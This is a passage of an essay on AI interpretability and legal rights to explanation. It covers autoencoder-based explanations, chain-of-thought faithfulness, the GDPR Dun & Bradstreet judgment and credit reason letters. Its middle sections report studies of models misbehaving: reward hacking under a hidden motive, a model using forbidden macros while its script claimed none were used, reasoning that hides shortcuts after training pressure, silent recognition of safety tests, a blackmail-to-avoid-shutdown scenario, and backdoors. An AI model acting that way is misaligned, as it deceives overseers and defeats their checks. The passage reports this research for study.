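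The theorem only proves that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find them. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear.

With a flexible map, this algorithm fit Pythia models of every size perfectly even when their parameters were random, although a random model can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map fit nearly perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. Similarly, the probe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found sentiment in a language model that had learned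 nothing.

When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorized the training names. Researchers can therefore reject some empty explanations by testing them on new cases. They could also allow only linear maps, but there is evidence that models store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map might miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Their results incline them to favor linear maps in this case, but they say they can't justify this formally.

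### Whether there has to be one correct explanation

Williams and colleagues think much of this research wrongly assumes that a network has one true division into parts. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, find more or fewer features depending on the researchers' settings. One setting might give a single feature for fever, and another separate features for mild and high fever. This variation seems like a defect only if one set of features has to be the right one. In biology, we can treat the firing of a neuron as a single event in a larger mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither is the one true description. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

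This answer works well when two explanations differ in their level of detail. It helps less with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level the same. The two algorithms describe the network's intermediate steps differently, and the biological comparison doesn't show whether both can be right.

Philosophy is also useful here because researchers use "feature" for two things. One is a pattern inside the model, which philosophers call the vehicle of a representation. The other is what the pattern stands for, its content. We can locate a vehicle precisely and still be wrong about its content. For example, researchers trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some described the results as the model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes generalized badly. They also argued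 that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behavior that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the patterns to test whether they affected outputs in the right way.

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation need only let us predict and control a model, so it may not matter that other explanations would too. Méloux and colleagues set out this position without fully endorsing it. They cite a dispute in which critics said an interpretability method could misrepresent a model's mechanism, and the method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still allowed prediction and control.

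The two sides are closer than this suggests. Williams and colleagues also judge explanations partly by prediction and intervention, and Levinstein and Herrmann mostly asked for better prediction and intervention. The pragmatist's difficulty is that nobody can run every test, so an explanation that has passed so far may fail on new inputs, like the map that failed on new names. To decide which inputs to try next, researchers need to know what claim about the network they are testing, and that is partly a philosophical question.

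*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to work that it can test on current models. In a longer post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team regrets having judged sparse autoencoders in 2024 by how accurately they reconstructed activations. The team could reduce the error, but couldn't tell what a smaller error meant. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

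The team's approach resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to start from the end-task, and it makes failure easier to recognize. One reader objected that the most important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, are hard to justify in advance by their uses. That seems right about basic science, but the objection is weaker when a developer has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release.

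### Turning activations into text

Sparse autoencoders leave people with thousands of patterns to name. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, introduced a method that produces descriptions in English directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study:

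1. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

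A system that always predicted the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can do well on this score without being readable or related to what the activation represents. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled as the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given passages of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They later penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. The descriptions sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because they were modeled on Opus's guesses about such thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

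They used the method to investigate several odd behaviors in Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the results in other ways:

| Behavior | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model planned to end on "rabbit" before it started the line | Changing the plan to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | The model represented the user as a native Russian speaker | Researchers found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
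| Reporting 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492 | The model used an answer it had worked out earlier | A separate analysis of its features agreed |

To change the rhyme, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and edited related words. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, then added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation.

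They also tested whether the wording of the verbalizer's descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so there was little sign of one.

The method also helped with auditing. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. This led to dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor using the method, without access to the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other interpretability tools.

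### Identifying an activation and explaining it

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that in other models, including Qwen and Gemma, standard training made the descriptions more useful but also added unsupported details. Both results suggest that better reconstruction doesn't make descriptions more truthful.

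Anthropic's announcement defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction only shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Jack's patient number, for example, identifies his record perfectly without describing his health. A false description can also identify something. If the verbalizer always mentioned the same king for activations from texts about a Korean dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to use the king's name as a label for the dynasty, even when the original text didn't mention him.

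The Anthropic results give this objection some support. Deleting false claims related to the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, so false claims can apparently help the reconstructor. Deleting true claims did the most damage, which is encouraging, but the differences were too noisy to test individual claims reliably. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also rejects reconstruction quality as a test of whether a particular claim is faithful.

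The intervention tests are better evidence because their outcome depends on the original model's behavior. In one, the researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one. They changed the reward to a penalty in the descriptions and used the difference to alter the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

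Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think it shows less, because changing the activation in this way may amount to giving the model a new instruction, which it then follows. The experiment shows that some internal state affects the choice of number, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency to produce certain outputs. In Williams and colleagues' terms, the experiment makes the vehicle fairly clear but not its content.

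The same doubt applies to the finding that has attracted the most interest, that models may recognize safety tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions in more than 5% of transcripts referred to being tested, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it in writing. The rate of these references rose when researchers strengthened a pattern associated with being tested, fell when they weakened it, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked only the artificial style of the prompts would behave the same way.

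### The reasons that models write

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can contribute to the answer because the model reads its earlier words when it produces the next ones. If Jack's model writes that his heart rate is high, those words can affect the diagnosis that follows.

But the model also computes a great deal that it doesn't write down, and its training doesn't normally check the written reasons against this computation. Models learn to write from human text, which is full of sensible explanations, so they can explain an answer sensibly however they arrived at it. The explanation can then be plausible without being faithful to the computation. The dispute about attention weights concerned a similar gap, but an attention heatmap at least comes from numbers that the model used.

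Sometimes a language model's written reasoning visibly contradicts its answer. Opus 4.6 occasionally worked through a math problem, repeatedly got 24, and still gave 48 as its answer. Researchers suspected that it had memorized a wrong answer to the problem. If it had always written 48 in its reasoning too, nobody would have noticed from the text that the reasoning wasn't producing the answer.

Researchers can find less obvious cases by adding a cue that changes a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. They don't need a theory of the model's internals, because comparing answers with and without the cue shows that the cue changed the answer. The reward experiment used this method. Without the instruction about rewards, Opus always gave an odd number, as the user asked. With it, Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

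The mention rate was zero, but the published example of an answer is just the number 42, which leaves no room for reasons. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably with the public version of the model. The experiment shows that a cue can control an answer without appearing in the text, but it doesn't show how often this happens when a model gives a long explanation.

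An example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is more worrying because the text was misleading as well as incomplete. The instructions prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway, and its script included a variable indicating that no macros had been used.

#### When training changes the written reasons

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had become more honest. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

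This result shows that the faithfulness of a model's written reasons can change during training. LIME applies the same formula to every model, but a chain of thought is generated by the model itself, and training that rewards or penalizes the text can make it less informative. A faithfulness measurement from one version may therefore not hold for the next, and a hospital that saw only the written reasons couldn't detect the change.

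#### Whether a model can report on itself

Asking a model directly about its internal states also raises the question of whether it has any special access to them. Early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. Williams and colleagues explain that accuracy alone doesn't show special access, because a language model has read a lot about systems like itself and can often guess correctly how it will behave, much as a doctor can guess how a patient will react to a drug.

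Philosophers and AI researchers jointly designed a better test. A model has special access if it predicts its own behavior better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. In related work, researchers altered models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the results show that models can detect that something has changed, but do not show that they have direct access to what changed. An accurate report of the reasons for Jack's diagnosis would require this kind of direct access.

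### What unlimited computing power would solve

We can separate the technical difficulties from the conceptual ones by imagining unlimited computing power. The amount of computation that natural language autoencoders need would then no longer be a problem. At present, each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Training an autoencoder for Gemma, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 advanced chips.

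Coverage would improve too. Each autoencoder reads only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. In the auditing test, autoencoders at a later layer detected the model's strange habits but not the motive behind them. In the experiments on safety tests, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. This sampling missed suspicions that the model had openly written in a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

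Coverage might still have gaps. A model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior) may be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can detect it. If so, a thorough set of descriptions with nothing suspicious in them would not rule out a backdoor.

More computing power would not solve the problem of uniqueness. The XOR network had thousands of perfect explanations, although it is so small that computing power was hardly a limit. More power could worsen the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, because researchers could train more flexible maps, which fit more algorithms. Researchers have to decide what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm before they can count how many it carries out.

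Even if computing were free, someone would still have to choose the right level of description. They would have to decide, for example, whether to call a model's state a belief about being tested or a response to the style of a prompt, and whether the difference matters for their purpose. Barbiero and colleagues choose the level in advance by fixing a user's vocabulary, but a model that is interpretable in one vocabulary may not be in another. Jack's doctor may want a model that works with symptoms and test results, while the model's developer may need one described in terms of tokens and layers.

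## The law as a test case

A judge deciding a case can't leave the meaning of "explanation" open, as researchers can. One such case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

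The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organization makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It claimed trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. CK challenged this in a second court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

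### What the Court required

The Court started with the wording of the GDPR, which varies between the EU's languages. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish. In English and German, it can mean either easy to understand or of some value. Gilpin and colleagues see this kind of variety as a serious problem for XAI. The Court treated the meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and understandable.

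The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows. This is hard to do without understanding the reasons for a decision. The Court concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and a company can't refuse to give one because its system is complex.

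Sending CK a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company therefore can't meet its legal duty with a complete list of a network's weights, the kind of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues defend.

The Court didn't name any XAI methods, but we can match its requirements to them.

| What the Court said | Closest type of method | Main difficulty |
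|---|---|---|
| The person must understand which personal data the system used | A list of inputs, perhaps with feature attribution | A system may receive data that have no effect on the result |
| The explanation must describe the procedure actually applied | A readable model, or a rule with a known error rate | LIME and similar methods only approximate the model |
| It must be concise and intelligible | A short rule or a counterfactual explanation | Short summaries of complex models can be inaccurate |
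| It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result | A counterfactual explanation | One counterfactual doesn't reveal the rule behind it |

The last row is a suggestion about credit profiles, which the Austrian court could accept or reject. The suggestion is vague about how much CK should learn. Because the Court referred to the extent of the change, a company would probably be safer giving a threshold or several examples than a single counterfactual. Either could be accurate and intelligible, as the Court requires, although Afroogh and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations of complex models can be both.

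### Whether the company's account was true

The score that Dun & Bradstreet sent CK indicated very good credit, which was hard to square with a refusal over €10 a month. The second Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's information was contrary to the facts. It appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
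- the formula behind the score;
- the value that she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. Someone could then test whether the formula reproduced the listed scores.

The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's list. It held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

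An expert could use this information to test the company's account, but the judgment doesn't specify a test. A court can define explanation well enough for one purpose, such as contesting a decision, but its definition can't make an explanation faithful. Official acceptance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The enforcing authority in Vienna, for example, had accepted Dun & Bradstreet's account despite the signs that it was wrong.

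### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's 2024 AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain AI systems. Two of its articles, *Article 13* and *Article 86*, deal with explanations, and the European Commission publishes their current text.

| | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
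| Article 13 | The provider, which develops the system | The deployer, which uses it | A system transparent enough to interpret, with instructions |
| Article 86 | The deployer | A person affected by its decision | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 13 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", any technical capabilities it has to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording leaves unclear whether every provider has to build such capabilities. The article requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output, but it doesn't specify how much transparency this takes.

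Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects if they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation is of the deployer's decision rather than the model's output. A bank might say that its model gave the applicant a low score, that low scores normally lead to refusal, and that the loan officer saw no reason for an exception. This describes the system's role quite well, but it doesn't tell the applicant why the score was low. A court may have to settle the conceptual question of whether the "main elements" of the decision include the reasons for the score.

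Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness. Software that diagnoses patients normally falls under the rules for medical devices, which Annex I lists. Jack therefore probably couldn't use Article 86, although his hospital would benefit from Article 13.

#### Which dates apply

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 will now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027.

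The new regulation didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's starting date as August 2, 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Few people can therefore expect to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, although a court might read these provisions differently.

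Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, written shortly before the Act's adoption, called the article's added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. The Court has since confirmed the GDPR right, so Article 86 is likely to mainly benefit people whose cases a human decides with the help of AI.

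### Principal reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an application to give the specific principal reasons, at least on request. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. However, it doesn't have to describe its procedure or explain how each factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can simply list "length of credit history".

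A feature attribution method produces something very similar, so a lender could calculate SHAP scores and report the features that lowered the result most. The lender would have to choose a baseline, how to treat correlated features and how many reasons to give.

Suppose a lender adds up points for four features and refuses an applicant whose total is too low. The table gives each feature's marginal SHAP score, once with all applicants as the baseline and once with only those who narrowly passed. In this model, the score is the feature's points per unit times the applicant's distance from the baseline average.

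| Feature | Points per unit | This applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, narrowly passed | SHAP score, all applicants | SHAP score, narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | +1 | 40 | 50 | 46 | −10 | −6 |
| Credit history (years) | +3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −6 | −18 |
| Debt (% of income) | −1 | 45 | 30 | 38 | −15 | −7 |
| Missed payments | −8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −8 | −12 |

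The two main reasons for the refusal are debt and income when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but a short credit history and missed payments when the comparison is with those who narrowly passed. Two letters about the same refusal could therefore have no reason in common, even though both sets of scores are exact. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either baseline. The second seems better for someone who wants to know what kept them from being approved, because its scores add up to the 43 points that separate this applicant from the average person who narrowly passed.

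Correlated features can also change which reasons the letter lists. Suppose the lender replaces its debt figure with two almost identical measures of debt, each with half the points. Compared with all applicants, each measure now scores about −7.5, so both rank behind income and missed payments. A letter with two reasons would no longer mention debt, although the applicant's total score would be almost the same as before. The lender could add the two debt scores together, but with less similar features it would have to judge which ones to combine. Even then, retraining the model could change the order of correlated features.

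Conditional SHAP scores have a different problem, because they can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. The commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the lender's system actually scored, so marginal scores are the safer choice.

The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In this example, four reasons would cover every feature, and the baseline would affect only their order. But a model with hundreds of inputs may have dozens that each lowered the score a little, and the lender has to leave most of them out.

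#### The withdrawn guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used to offer guidance on these letters. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. It also warned that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for some models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that lenders couldn't pick reasons from the bureau's sample form unless those reasons accurately described why they had refused the applicant.

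The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the bureau withdrew several items about credit refusals based on AI or complex models, and that it might reissue some of its withdrawn guidance. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, because the statute and Regulation B require them. The law firm Venable expects federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits to continue (*CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). Lenders now have less official guidance on when an explanation of a complex model is accurate enough.

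### The case against legal explanations

Both legal systems assume that giving people reasons is worthwhile. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, question whether this holds when the reasons come from XAI. They identify four purposes that reasons serve in law:

1. They improve decisions, because people who have to justify themselves tend to decide more slowly and carefully.
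2. They support due process by helping people contest decisions.
3. They respect people as autonomous agents.
4. They strengthen the decision maker's authority by making decisions easier to accept.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that XAI can't serve the first purpose, since an algorithm doesn't become more careful because someone will explain its output. For the second, methods such as SHAP give only clues that an expert has to investigate, and most people would struggle to read a SHAP chart. The lender's and applicant's interests also conflict, so the lender may have a motive to give a misleading explanation. They also doubt that automated explanations can serve the third purpose, though they leave the deeper philosophical questions open.

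They think explanations serve the fourth purpose very well, and they worry that people may accept a bad decision because it comes with a convincing explanation. They cite the placebo experiment by Eiband and colleagues, as well as evidence that language models can write coherent justifications for wrong answers. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, but acknowledge that they offer no alternative.

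The argument about the first purpose gives too little weight to the people who choose the model. A lender that has to send out thousands of refusal letters might feel pressure to justify itself, even though an algorithm can't. If the model keeps producing reasons that the lender can't defend, the lender has a motive to fix the model or use a readable one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that there may be some effect on designers and deployers but expect it to be weak. How strong it is remains an empirical question, and they call for more research.

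Another good reply concerns due process. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know why an algorithm made them. An explanation can help without revealing a model's whole logic. If a letter gives two missed payments as the main reason for a refusal, an applicant who has never missed a payment knows what to dispute.

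The worry about authority is harder to answer, because applicants usually can't tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely persuasive. But after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a European court or regulator can obtain the information behind a disputed explanation, even if the company calls it a trade secret. An expert could then remove the two missed payments from the applicant's record, run the model again and see whether the result changes. The danger that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe is greatest when nobody makes this check, which is probably usually the case, since few people are likely to go to court over a €10 phone contract.
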